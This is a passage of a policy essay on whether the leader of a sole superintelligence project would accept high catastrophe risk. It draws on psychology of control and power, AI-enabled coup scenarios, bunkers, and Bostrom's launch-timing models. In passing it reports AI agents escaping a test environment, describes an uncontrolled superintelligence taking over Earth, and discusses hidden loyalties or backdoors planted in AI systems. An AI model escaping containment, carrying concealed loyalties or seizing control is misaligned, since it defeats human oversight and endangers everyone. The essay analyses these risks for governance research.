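*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts by what they expect from the technology. Holders of the "dominance doctrine" think the first developer of superintelligence will be able to overpower everyone else, while holders of the "extinction doctrine" think humanity will lose control of it. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will improve, and both accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence could outmanoeuvre people. They disagree about whether anyone will work out how to control it in time, so a believer in dominance who changed their mind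 on that point would see a mortal threat instead of a prize. The paper acknowledges that many experts hedge between the camps. Two of its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

Some people inside the leading companies doubt that their companies' control of AI is good enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both spoke after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment, which gave them a new reason for doubt.

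This is good evidence that an illusion of control isn't universal among people who build frontier AI. It is weaker evidence about the people who make the final decisions, since researchers can be worried while their chief executive is not. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in the same report, also warns that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite.

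### Choosing a lottery ticket

People have an illusion of control when they think they have more influence over an outcome than they do. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) proposed that this happens when a game of chance resembles a game of skill. Competing, making choices, handling familiar things and being actively involved all help in games of skill, so people feel more confident when a game of chance involves them too.

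In one of Langer's studies, people cut cards against an opponent who acted either confident or nervous, and they bet more against the nervous one. In another, some people chose their own lottery ticket and others received one, though all the tickets had the same chance of winning. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) reports that when Langer's team offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96.

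The lottery result has not held up well. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 1995 report by Kühberger and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the result and a related finding in four experiments and failed each time. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, point out that Langer's tickets carried pictures of football players, letters or symbols. People may have charged more for a ticket because they liked the picture, or because they expected to regret selling a winning ticket they had picked.

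Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people. In one of them, each participant received 50 cents and could bet any part of it on the roll of a die. People bet 21 cents on average whether they chose their number or received a random one. The results were similar when the odds were hard to calculate or unknown. When choosers did seem more confident, they had usually believed beforehand that some options were luckier. For example, if a few people think the middle ticket is special, they will pick it when they can and rate their chances highly, but most of them will get a different ticket if tickets are assigned at random.

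Monson and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. A computer put a $1 prize in one of three boxes at random, and participants estimated each box's chance of holding it. About 22% gave unequal chances, whether or not they had picked their own box. Superstitious people and people with gambling problems were more likely to do so.

These experiments undermine the claim that making a choice is enough to make people feel in control. They leave Langer's other triggers mostly untested, and they use games in which nobody has any control, whereas the head of an AI project has some. Klusowski and colleagues mention another explanation for earlier findings, which is that people's estimates of their own control drift towards the middle. Someone with almost no control can hardly underestimate it, so they tend to overestimate it, while someone with nearly full control tends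 to underestimate it. If k is really 10%, an honest but uncertain leader will probably guess too high, and if it is 95%, they will probably guess too low.

People who agree to run an AI project probably believed it was controllable before they took the job, so their confidence may be high even if the job itself adds nothing to it. Similarly, the least worried people are the most likely to start AI companies.

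### What power does to a person's judgement

A leader has far more authority than a lottery player, and five studies by Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006) tested whether power makes people feel safer. Insurance Journal's *Powerful People Take More Risks, Study Says* (2006), which reprints a university press release, gives the details.

Students with a stronger sense of power were more hopeful about their own futures, even about events they couldn't influence, such as air turbulence. In another study, students put into a powerful frame of mind gave lower estimates of dangers in the wider world, including floods, fires and heart disease. This finding is closely relevant to AI because a leader's p is also an estimate of a danger in the world. Students who felt powerful also favoured a riskier plan for a struggling car maker and, in a mock job negotiation,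 took the risk of revealing more about what they wanted.

The researchers found that powerful people took more risks because they were more optimistic about the dangers, not because they believed more in their own abilities. The effect weakened when powerful people felt responsible for others. A leader who truly feels responsible for eight billion people might therefore be more careful than the average result implies.

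Nathanael Fast and colleagues tested people's sense of control more directly in *Illusory Control* (2009). Participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. They could then win money by predicting the roll of a die, and they chose whether to roll it themselves or let the experimenter roll it. Everyone in the powerful group chose to roll, compared with 58% of the powerless group. Who rolls a fair die doesn't affect the chance of winning, so the preference looks like an illusion of control, although people may also just enjoy rolling dice.

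Replication results are mixed. Rinderknecht (2019), in *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power*, tried to reproduce work by Fast and colleagues with online workers. The replication failed when the workers had to write about a memory, a task many of them dislike, but succeeded when the study used another method to make them feel powerful.

The most serious challenge comes from *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021). When an experimenter asks someone to remember being powerful and then asks about risk, the participant can guess the hypothesis and answer to fit it. The paper compared this memory task with giving people real power. In each group of seven, one person divided lottery tickets among five others while the seventh watched. The person dividing the tickets couldn't keep any, and the instructions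 didn't mention power.

Their study had 1,632 participants. Participants were more likely to guess the hypothesis after the memory task, or when the researchers asked them how powerful they felt. Power made people describe themselves as slightly more willing to take risks, but it had no significant effect on either measure that used real money. However, handing out lottery tickets for five minutes gives someone little power, so the null result doesn't show how leading a powerful company for ten years affects risk-taking.

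It is therefore uncertain whether power makes people reckless. There is somewhat better evidence that the people who want power most are already inclined to gamble. Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen (2025), in *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences*, found that people with a strong wish to dominate others were more likely to take risks and to expect them to pay off. Removing a project's rivals would not change this, since the same people may compete to lead it.

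### Crises that happened to end well

Nuclear crises are a better analogy than dice because leaders had some control over them, though less than some of them thought. Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that overconfidence in the controllability of nuclear weapons is a danger. He reviews research on the limits of prediction and control, and studies failures to learn from past crises, which are especially clear in France. He also worries that the last senior witnesses of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis are dying, leaving power with people who never experienced how close it came to nuclear war.

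In October 1962, American officials did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear warheads. Some of them favoured an invasion, which could have met a nuclear response they hadn't planned for. Afterwards it was easy to credit the peaceful ending to good management, because the officials who had managed the crisis survived to explain their decisions.

A clean record is weak evidence of control when there are only a few cases. If each of five crises had a 20% chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would still get through all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the survivors would see five successes out of five. A sole developer that had shut down several misbehaving models could likewise overestimate its control. Each shutdown would show only that the developer could stop that model, and the first model too capable to stop might look much like the others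 beforehand.

Rose McDermott's *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026) connects this kind of error to the form of government. Many leaders of new nuclear powers run personal regimes, where institutions and public opinion do little to restrain them, so their own biases have more influence on decisions. The biases she lists include overconfidence and the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. An AI project run by one dominant founder resembles a personal regime in this respect, whether or not it has competitors.

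### Whether a leader without rivals would feel safer

If power inflates confidence, making one project more powerful than all others might inflate its leader's confidence further. If that project were the only one, its leader would have no competitors to point out mistakes and no competitors' accidents to learn from. Khademi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with power tended to ignore advice, although much of the research on power has the weaknesses they describe.

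Research on rivalry suggests the opposite. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) defines rivalry as a relationship that makes winning matter more than the prize alone would justify. Rivalry usually grows between similar, evenly matched competitors who meet repeatedly, a description that fits the leading AI companies well. The paper's analysis of individual National Football League plays found that teams took more risks against rivals than against other opponents.

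The researchers then had people compete face to face in a laboratory. Those facing a rival took more risks, focused more on possible gains than on possible losses, and were more physiologically aroused. The researchers had considered that the threat to self-esteem might instead make people more cautious, but they did not find this. A failed gamble doesn't kill a football coach, but one could kill an AI leader, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI. Still, there is no obvious reason for its direction to reverse.

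Security seems to matter as well as power. Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky (*Something to lose and nothing to gain*, 2011) found in four studies that powerful people in unstable positions took more risks than those in stable ones. The tasks included blackjack and a game in which players earn more the further they pump up a balloon, but risk bursting it. The researchers attributed the difference to stress, partly because directly putting people under stress also made them take more risks.

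A sole developer would be calmer if its monopoly were secure than if it expected a treaty to collapse or a government to replace its leadership the next year. A temporary monopoly could therefore lose some of its calming effect near its end, when the developer's systems would be most capable.

Langer's theory also gives a reason for caution, since competition was one of the triggers for overconfidence she identified. By analogy with her card players, a front-runner watching a clumsy competitor might feel more in control than a project with no competitors, though no one has tested this with AI developers.

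Removing rivals would probably make leaders a little less willing to gamble, and there is no good evidence that it would greatly inflate their sense of control. It would also give them more real control, because they would have time to test a system and to wait if a test went badly. The remaining danger is a leader who is sure of k by temperament and works with nobody who has the authority to disagree. A joint project can reduce that danger by requiring consent from people who didn't choose the leader and don't depend on them.

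### Expecting to hold power afterwards

Unlike an overconfident belief, a leader's expectation of power could be correct. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examine this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who seizes a country has always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and those people could refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, a small group might no longer need them.

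Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly build AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could plant a hidden loyalty in systems that the army and government then adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or attack computer networks. The last route is easiest for a project far ahead of everyone else, as a sole developer would be.

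Amadori and colleagues similarly warn that a democracy that won a race to superintelligence might not stay democratic, because whoever controlled the system could escape the usual political checks. They mention a "snap coup" carried out through a backdoor that an engineer or outside hacker had planted in the system.

If a leader values lasting, unrivalled power as much as 20 extra years of life, L1 in the decision rule becomes 50 + 20h, where h is the leader's chance of holding that power after a successful launch. In a race between five equal teams, h is one in five, L1 is 54, and the break-even risk is 14/54, or 26%. If there are no rivals and the leader is certain of holding power, L1 is 70 and the break-even risk is 30/70, or 43%.

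So removing rivals can make a self-interested leader more willing to risk everyone's life, because the prize is bigger and more certain. The comparison leaves out the fear of living under a rival's rule, a strong reason to race that a sole developer would not have. It also assumes that a leader who gives up the launch loses only the prize. Someone who already enjoys running the world's only frontier AI project has more to lose. If the position is worth five years to them, L0 rises to 45 and the break-even risk falls from 43% to 36%.

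The value of 20 years is made up, and people surely differ widely. Many would find the power a burden, but the job would attract people who want it. Ithurburn and colleagues' results suggest that people who want power also tend to be comfortable with risk.

A joint project could lower h by dividing control, as MacAskill's plan would with its voting rules and kill switches. If such rules left the leader with a 10% chance of lasting power, L1 would be 52 and the break-even risk 23%, close to the original 20%. Much of the motive disappears if the leader believes the rules will hold. Davidson and colleagues also recommend auditing for hidden loyalties and sharing access to the strongest capabilities among several institutions, which would lower h for a company's chief executive too.

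### What technologists have said about shelters, and what they have built

Rich people in the technology industry have talked about surviving disasters for at least a decade. Evan Osnos collected many of their accounts in *Doomsday Prep for the Super-Rich* (The New Yorker, 2017). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought some kind of "apocalypse insurance", such as a hideaway. Some of the people Osnos met feared a public backlash against the wealthy, and others feared a breakdown of government after a natural disaster, but few feared a superintelligence.

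In Tad Friend's profile *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny* (2016), published less than a year after Altman co-founded OpenAI, Altman said he worried about an engineered virus, an attack by AI and a nuclear war over scarce resources. He said he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land at Big Sur in California that he could fly to. The gas masks and antibiotics would be far more useful against a virus than against an attack by AI.

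According to people the journalist Karen Hao interviewed for *Empire of AI* (2025), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said at a 2023 meeting that the company would definitely build a bunker before releasing AGI, and that going into it would be optional. In Hao's account, the bunker was meant to protect the researchers from governments and others who might fight over the technology. The plan therefore assumed that the attackers would be people rather than the AI itself. Hao does not report that construction began.

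People's actual preparations have been more modest. Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, told Osnos that he had laser eye surgery partly to improve his chances in a disaster. Others bought land or stored supplies. Mark Zuckerberg has the most substantial project connected to a frontier AI company. Wired reported in December 2023 that plans for his estate on the Hawaiian island of Kauai included an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet. Zuckerberg later played it down as something like a basement. Hurricanes are an ordinary reason to want a shelter there, and Zuckerberg has called fears of an AI takeover hysterical, so the shelter is weak evidence of how he views that risk.

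Asked about a bunker at a Wall Street Journal event in 2023, Altman said that he had structures but wouldn't call them a bunker, and that none of it would help if AGI went wrong. In a 2025 podcast he described reinforced concrete basements and again declined to call them a bunker. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that even a colony on Mars would not be a refuge from AI. According to a 2017 Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd, Musk told him people would need one in case AI turned on them, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there.

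Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, objected on other grounds. He told Osnos that he disliked the idea that technologists should be spared even when the failure was their own. That idea would be dangerous if an AI leader held it, but none of these accounts shows that an AI leader took a bigger risk because they had somewhere to hide.

### Officials who expected to survive nuclear war

Government officials have expressed stronger confidence in shelters. Robert Scheer, a *Los Angeles Times* reporter, interviewed members of the Reagan administration for *With Enough Shovels* (1982). The title comes from T. K. Jones, a deputy under-secretary of defence responsible for nuclear forces, who thought that "if there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it".

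His plan, as the London Review of Books' *Under the Staircase* describes it, was to dig a hole, lay a couple of doors over it and pile three feet of earth on top. Kirkus Reviews (1982) quotes his explanation that "it's the dirt that does it". Dirt does block radiation from fallout. Roughly every 3.6 inches of packed earth halves the gamma radiation, so three feet halves it ten times and lets through about a thousandth. But the shelter would not protect people close to the explosions, or preserve the food supply, medicine and sanitation that survivors would need once they climbed out.

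Jones was talking about the whole population, so his belief made nuclear war look less terrible for everybody, not just for officials with places in government bunkers. According to the Peace Calendar, Richard Perle, another senior defence official, told Scheer that he worried less about what would happen in a nuclear exchange than about how the nuclear balance affected America's willingness to take risks in local conflicts. On this view, confidence about nuclear war influences many smaller decisions long before anyone faces such a war.

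The reporter who collected these statements was alarmed by them, and officials had reasons to sound confident in public, since a threat to fight works better if the enemy believes it. The statements still show that people with access to detailed studies of a weapon can believe there is a surprisingly simple way to survive it.

### Which AI disasters a shelter could help with

Researchers have studied how a small group might survive a global catastrophe in a refuge and then rebuild. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead looked for cases where a purpose-built shelter would make the difference between recovery and extinction, and found few. In many disasters enough people would survive elsewhere, and in the most extreme ones the people in the shelter would die too. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson later compared island nations as refuges from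 a severe pandemic or a nuclear winter, and ranked Australia and New Zealand among the best.

They asked whether humanity would survive, but a selfish leader cares only about surviving personally. A shelter would help such a leader in many disasters that would not threaten the species. If someone used AI to design a virus, a sealed building with food and filtered air could keep its occupants alive until the outbreak passed or a vaccine arrived. If AI helped to start a nuclear war, a remote shelter would protect against fallout, and stored food would help during the bad harvests that followed. A shelter would also be useful if AI caused mass unemployment and riots.

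Unlike radiation or an epidemic, a superintelligence that had escaped control would not fade. Amadori and colleagues describe the fear that such a system would take the Earth's resources for its own purposes and might cover the surface with data centres and power plants. People in a bunker would eventually need to come out into a world the system controlled. It could also find them earlier, because underground construction needs contractors, deliveries and ventilation, all of which leave traces. If humanity handed over control gradually, as companies and governments came to depend on AI, there might never be a day when it made sense to enter the shelter.

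Shelters therefore help least in a total catastrophe, the outcome that is supposed to frighten a sole developer's leaders. A shelter can still weaken their motive to avoid that outcome if they picture "AI catastrophe" as a pandemic or a war and feel that they have taken precautions against it.

### How much survival is worth

Suppose a leader believes that a shelter gives them an even chance of living 20 more years after a catastrophe, so C is half of 20, or 10. If they expect to live 40 more years without a launch and 50 after a successful one, their break-even risk is (50 − 40) / (50 − 10), or 25%. Even this fairly optimistic belief raises the break-even risk by only five percentage points from the 20% for someone who expects to die.

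A more realistic estimate raises the break-even risk by less. If the leader values years in a bunker at half of ordinary years because they would be unpleasant, C is 5 and the break-even risk is 22%. If the leader also accepts that a shelter would help in only a quarter of the catastrophes they fear, C falls to 1.25 and the break-even risk to about 20.5%. For the break-even risk to reach 50%, C would have to be 30, which means the leader would have to be confident of something close to a normal remaining lifetime after the disaster.

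Expected survival matters more when the leader also expects power, as the same formula shows:

| What the leader expects | L1 | C | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years from success, death in a catastrophe | 50 | 0 | 20% |
| The same, with an even chance of 20 years in a shelter | 50 | 10 | 25% |
| The same, with certainty of 20 years in a shelter | 50 | 20 | 33% |
| Power worth 20 more years, death in a catastrophe | 70 | 0 | 43% |
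| Power worth 20 more years, and an even chance of 20 years in a shelter | 70 | 10 | 50% |

With the larger prize, the same shelter adds seven points instead of five, but most of the increase still comes from the power. A leader's desire for power is also harder for outsiders to notice than a shelter, which needs a building permit, because the leader can describe the same launch as good for the world.

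## Hoping for a much longer life

Radical life extension would slow or stop ageing and add many decades or centuries to a leader's life, compared with the few years a shelter might add. It does not exist yet, but some of the people building AI expect superintelligence to develop it.

A leader who shares that expectation would still die of age or illness within a few decades if they called off the launch. If they launched and lost control, they would die sooner, but they would lose only the years in between. If the launch succeeded, they might live longer than anyone ever has. In the decision rule, this hope raises L1, the number of years the leader expects to live if the launch succeeds.

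Bostrom works through this argument in his paper on the timing of superintelligence. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. He points out that about 170,000 people already die every day. But a surgical patient normally risks only their own life, so the comparison fits a leader's reasoning about their own survival better than a decision that risks everyone's life.

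### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom's first model, the source of the 97% break-even risk, compares launching now with never launching. He gives the average person another 40 years without a launch, based on a world life expectancy of roughly 73 and a median age of a little over 30. He assumes that after a successful launch, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

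Even with a 90% chance of killing everyone at once, the launch gives an expected 140 years of life, against 40 without it, because people would live so long in the other 10% of cases.

The result doesn't depend entirely on the figure of 1,400. A gain of only 20 years lowers the break-even risk to 33%, but with the same gain the risk rises to 67% if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and to 93% if it is ten times as good. A leader who expects an ordinary lifespan in a much better world can therefore reach nearly the same conclusion as one who expects to live for centuries.

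Bostrom told a reader online that it would be highly misleading to treat a 97% risk as "acceptable". The figure is only the point beyond which launching no longer raises life expectancy, and he added that the model leaves out how the benefits are distributed and the falling value of extra years. The misreading is easy to make because the paper's own table of these figures is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

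Discounting, which means caring less about a year the further off it is, lowers the break-even risk. At a rate of 3% a year, the 40 years are worth about 18 years of present life, and the 1,400 are worth only about 33, because the later centuries count for almost nothing. This lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44%, and a 5% rate lowers it to 32%.

The other change is that each extra year may be worth less than the one before. Ten more years probably matter more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390 left. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which a life's value is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. This change alone lowers the break-even risk only to 93%, but combined with a 3% discount rate it lowers the risk to 35%.

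Even this curve implies a high tolerance for risk. Someone who followed it would accept a 40% chance of dying today if surviving would double the rest of their life. Bostrom himself remarks that few people would accept such a bet at a 50% chance of death, and many would surely refuse it at 40% too. Researchers estimated the curve from people's choices about ordinary lifespans, so nobody knows whether it holds for a lifespan of 1,400 years.

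### Waiting for a safer launch

A leader can usually do better than launching now or never, because safety work may reduce the danger in the meantime. Bostrom's second model adds this. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of dying before the launch (one in 40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful one (one in 1,400). Let r be the rate at which safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe. The leader does best by waiting until that chance has fallen to

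(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives an acceptable risk of 19%, so a leader who starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years. If the risk falls by half each year, the leader should wait 3.9 years, until it is about 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, a 69% risk is acceptable, so a leader facing a 50% risk would launch at once, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to justify the deaths during the delay.

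The option to wait restrains this leader more than any of the adjustments to the value of life. It lowers the highest risk at which they would launch from 97% to 19%. If success brought only ten extra years, as in the baseline, then under the same formula the leader would wait until the risk was about 4%. Hoping for more than a thousand extra years therefore makes the leader accept a much higher risk, but they are still far less reckless than in the first model.

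Adding discounting and quality of life shifts these figures in both directions. The table assumes that the danger falls by 10% a year, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
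| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 15% |
| Life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 25% |
| Extra years lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 21% |

Discounting the future usually makes the leader more willing to delay the launch, because it gives less weight to the distant centuries of a longer life. It has the opposite effect if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because someone who discounts the future wants the better life to start soon.

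### Why an old leader would hurry

Binder's model of deployment risk, which Bostrom cites, leads to a simpler rule. Binder wrote it for humanity, with d as the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, but it works equally well for one person if d is their yearly risk of dying while they wait. Let s be the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the danger, and R the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe. Suppose the prize is so large that the leader cares only about reaching it.

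To reach it, the leader must be alive at the launch, and the launch must succeed. Waiting another year costs d × (1 − R), the chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well. It gains s × R, the amount by which the danger falls. The leader should wait while the gain is larger and launch when the two are equal, which happens at

R = d / (d + s).

Suppose safety work cuts the danger by 10% a year. The approximate ages below come from recent official life tables for American men. The last column assumes the danger starts at 50% and the leader's own yearly risk of dying stays the same while they wait.

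| Yearly risk of dying | Typical age | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | early forties | 3% | 28 years |
| 2% | late sixties | 17% | 11 years |
| 6% | about 80 | 37% | 3 years |

Three men with the same hopes and the same evidence would therefore launch at very different levels of danger. The youngest wouldn't wait the full 28 years, because his risk of dying would rise as he aged. If he started waiting at 43, he would launch after about 16 years, at a risk of about 10%.

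Altman and Amodei are both in their early forties. If safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, a man of that age who wanted only to live for centuries, and who had no rivals, should wait to launch a superintelligence until the risk falls to about 3%. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% a year, he should launch at 23%, and a man of 80 should launch at 86%. Amodei has put the chance that things go really badly at 25%. If he launched at that level of risk, his hope of a longer life wouldn't explain it unless he also thought safety work was nearly useless.

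Heads of state are usually older than the heads of AI companies. Donald Trump turned 80 in June 2026, and Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping are in their seventies. An ordinary man in his seventies has about a 3% risk of dying each year, and the rule would have him launch at a 23% risk. These figures are probably too high for heads of state, who have better doctors, but an 80-year-old with half the normal risk for his age would also launch at 23%. Moving the project from a company to a government may therefore give the decision to someone with much less time to wait. The consent rules in MacAskill's plan would help prevent one elderly leader from rushing the launch.

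Binder also concludes that publishing safety research can make things worse. If a new technique cuts the danger from 50% to 35%, the 80-year-old has a reason to launch today, while the 43-year-old would still wait years. Publishing the technique does harm if the 80-year-old would otherwise have waited three years and other people would have used that time to stop him or make the system much safer.

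### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system, because they can then test it and use it to help with the research. He supposes that the danger falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

If such a system were ready today, the best pause would be 1.3 years for a starting risk of either 20% or 50%. That pause would end when the fast progress ends, and by then the risk would have roughly halved, to 10% or 26% respectively. For a starting risk of 5% the best pause would be 3.6 months, and for 80% it would be 6.3 years.

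In the model, a leader who controlled the whole timetable would hurry to finish the system and then pause before launching it. If the system is five years away and the risk is 20%, the best plan is to finish it at once and pause for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years earlier than planned. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a brief pause just before full deployment is often best, but that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early, push the work into secret projects, or leave a backlog of computing power that makes later progress more abrupt.

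The advice depends on the burst of safety progress, which nobody has observed because nobody has built the system. The model also places all the danger at launch. But a system could do harm while researchers were studying it, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment. If the finished system is dangerous even before launch, a leader has less reason to hurry to build it.

Testing can make a pause more useful. In another version of the model, the leader doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it during the safety work. The leader launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In one scenario, where the system arrives after five years of safety work, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. Bostrom adds that this only works if the people in charge let the results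 change their decision.

A sole developer is well placed to follow this advice, whereas Bostrom thinks the present front-runner has a lead of a few months at most, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years. But he also worries that a dominant project or an international body might delay forever. Officials who are neither old nor sick could always find that waiting a few more years suits them. Putting a younger and healthier group in charge makes a hasty launch less likely but raises the chance of never launching. Never launching is a serious loss only if one thinks a launch would eventually be safe enough.

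### Riches and extra years

Most people associate AI with economic growth more than with long life. The economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) examines whether the hope of wealth would have the same effect on a leader. In its model, a planner decides how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones assumes that a year of life is currently worth about six times what a person consumes in that year.

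How long the planner runs the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income is worth the same as the last, the planner runs it for 40 years. Incomes rise about 55-fold, and the chance that everyone dies in that time is about a third. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1, in economists' terms), the planner stops after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on in either case.

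If extra money loses value at the faster rate, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from six units to seven, so the planner would accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) chance of death for it. Doubling the length of life without making anybody richer would justify a risk of 50%, if later years count as much as earlier ones. Jones's paper finds the same pattern, which Bostrom summarises by saying that the tolerable risk rises greatly when AI also reduces mortality.

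The heads of AI companies are already rich, so more money should tempt them less than it tempts most people. But even a billionaire can't buy many extra years of life today, so there is reason to expect the hope of a longer life to influence them more than profit.

Later work makes the dilemma less stark by adding options. A 2024 extension by Houlden includes economic growth without AI and lets the planner reduce the danger by pausing or funding safety research. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones compares the danger with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its yearly output to avoid a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concludes that spending more than 1% of output every year on reducing AI risk can be worthwhile, even for people who don't value future generations.

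This matters for the hopeful leader because s, the rate of safety progress in the launch rule, isn't fixed. If more money doubled it from 10% to 20% a year, the 80-year-old would wait until the risk fell to 23% instead of 37%. A sole developer with public money could spend far more on safety than a company that has to ship a product, and a leader who badly wanted to live longer would have a selfish reason to do so.

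### What leaders have said and paid for

AI leaders' spending is the clearest evidence that they hope for longer lives. MIT Technology Review reported in 2023 that Altman had put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten healthy years to human life. OpenAI has since worked with Retro on a model that redesigns the proteins used to turn ordinary cells back into stem cells. In 2018 the same magazine reported that Altman had paid a $10,000 deposit to Nectome, a start-up that hoped to preserve people's brains so that others could one day upload them to a computer.

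These investments show that Altman takes long life seriously, but they are weak evidence that he would gamble for it. Retro aims to add ten years to people's lives, the same gain as in the decision rule's baseline, where the break-even risk is 20%. Ageing research is also an ordinary investment for a rich person, and Altman has invested more in nuclear fusion.

Amodei's hopes are more closely tied to AI. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He thought this might double the human lifespan to about 150 years, and that people who lived that long might see further advances soon enough to live as long as they wanted. He warned that nobody can be sure this is biologically possible. He has said in an interview that his father died of an illness that medicine learned to treat a few years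 later, so he may want fast progress more to prevent other people's deaths than his own.

Amodei's later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) deals mostly with the dangers. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who has written about AI risk for years, criticises both Amodei and Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*. He suspects that a desire for glory motivates Amodei to press on, and that Bostrom's paper could strengthen this motive. He gives no direct evidence for this beyond the tone of the last paragraph of Amodei's essay. Glory and long life are separate motives, though a superintelligence could satisfy both.

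Heads of state have expressed the hope too. In September 2025, a Chinese state broadcast of a military parade in Beijing picked up a conversation between Putin and Xi, who were both 72. Putin's interpreter said that people could keep replacing their organs, grow younger as they lived longer, and perhaps even become immortal. Xi replied that some predict people may live to 150 this century. Putin later confirmed to reporters that they had discussed the subject. Neither man mentioned AI, and the exchange was small talk rather than a statement of policy.

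Other leaders don't want much longer lives. Elon Musk said in a 2022 interview that very long lives would be bad for society, because people seldom change their minds and new ideas often don't catch on until the old generation dies. Some of the people who might lead a project do hope for a much longer life, but no public record shows any of them saying that they would accept a higher risk of catastrophe because of that hope.

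### Children, strangers and people not yet born

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, even though Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future matter enormously. Haggstrom accepts that the new paper states this limit openly, but calls the disclaimer a kind of deniability clause that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions as mere calculations while policymakers use them as advice.

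Some of Bostrom's online readers made the same complaint. He replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a sensible mixture of views. He added that philosophers often work out what a single view implies before combining it with others, and that his earlier papers had done the same for future people. He also doubted that governments give future generations much weight in practice, since governments leave them growing debts.

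His defence works for a philosophy paper, but a leader who already cared mainly about living longer might read the paper and miss the qualification, as Haggstrom fears.

One reader rebuilt the timing model to test the effect of a little concern for future people. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a selfish person would launch after eight months and expect to live 1,120 more years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that expected life would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and could still expect 1,008 years. The same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years in every case the reader tested. Because the expected life is so long, modest concern for future people makes the launch much safer.

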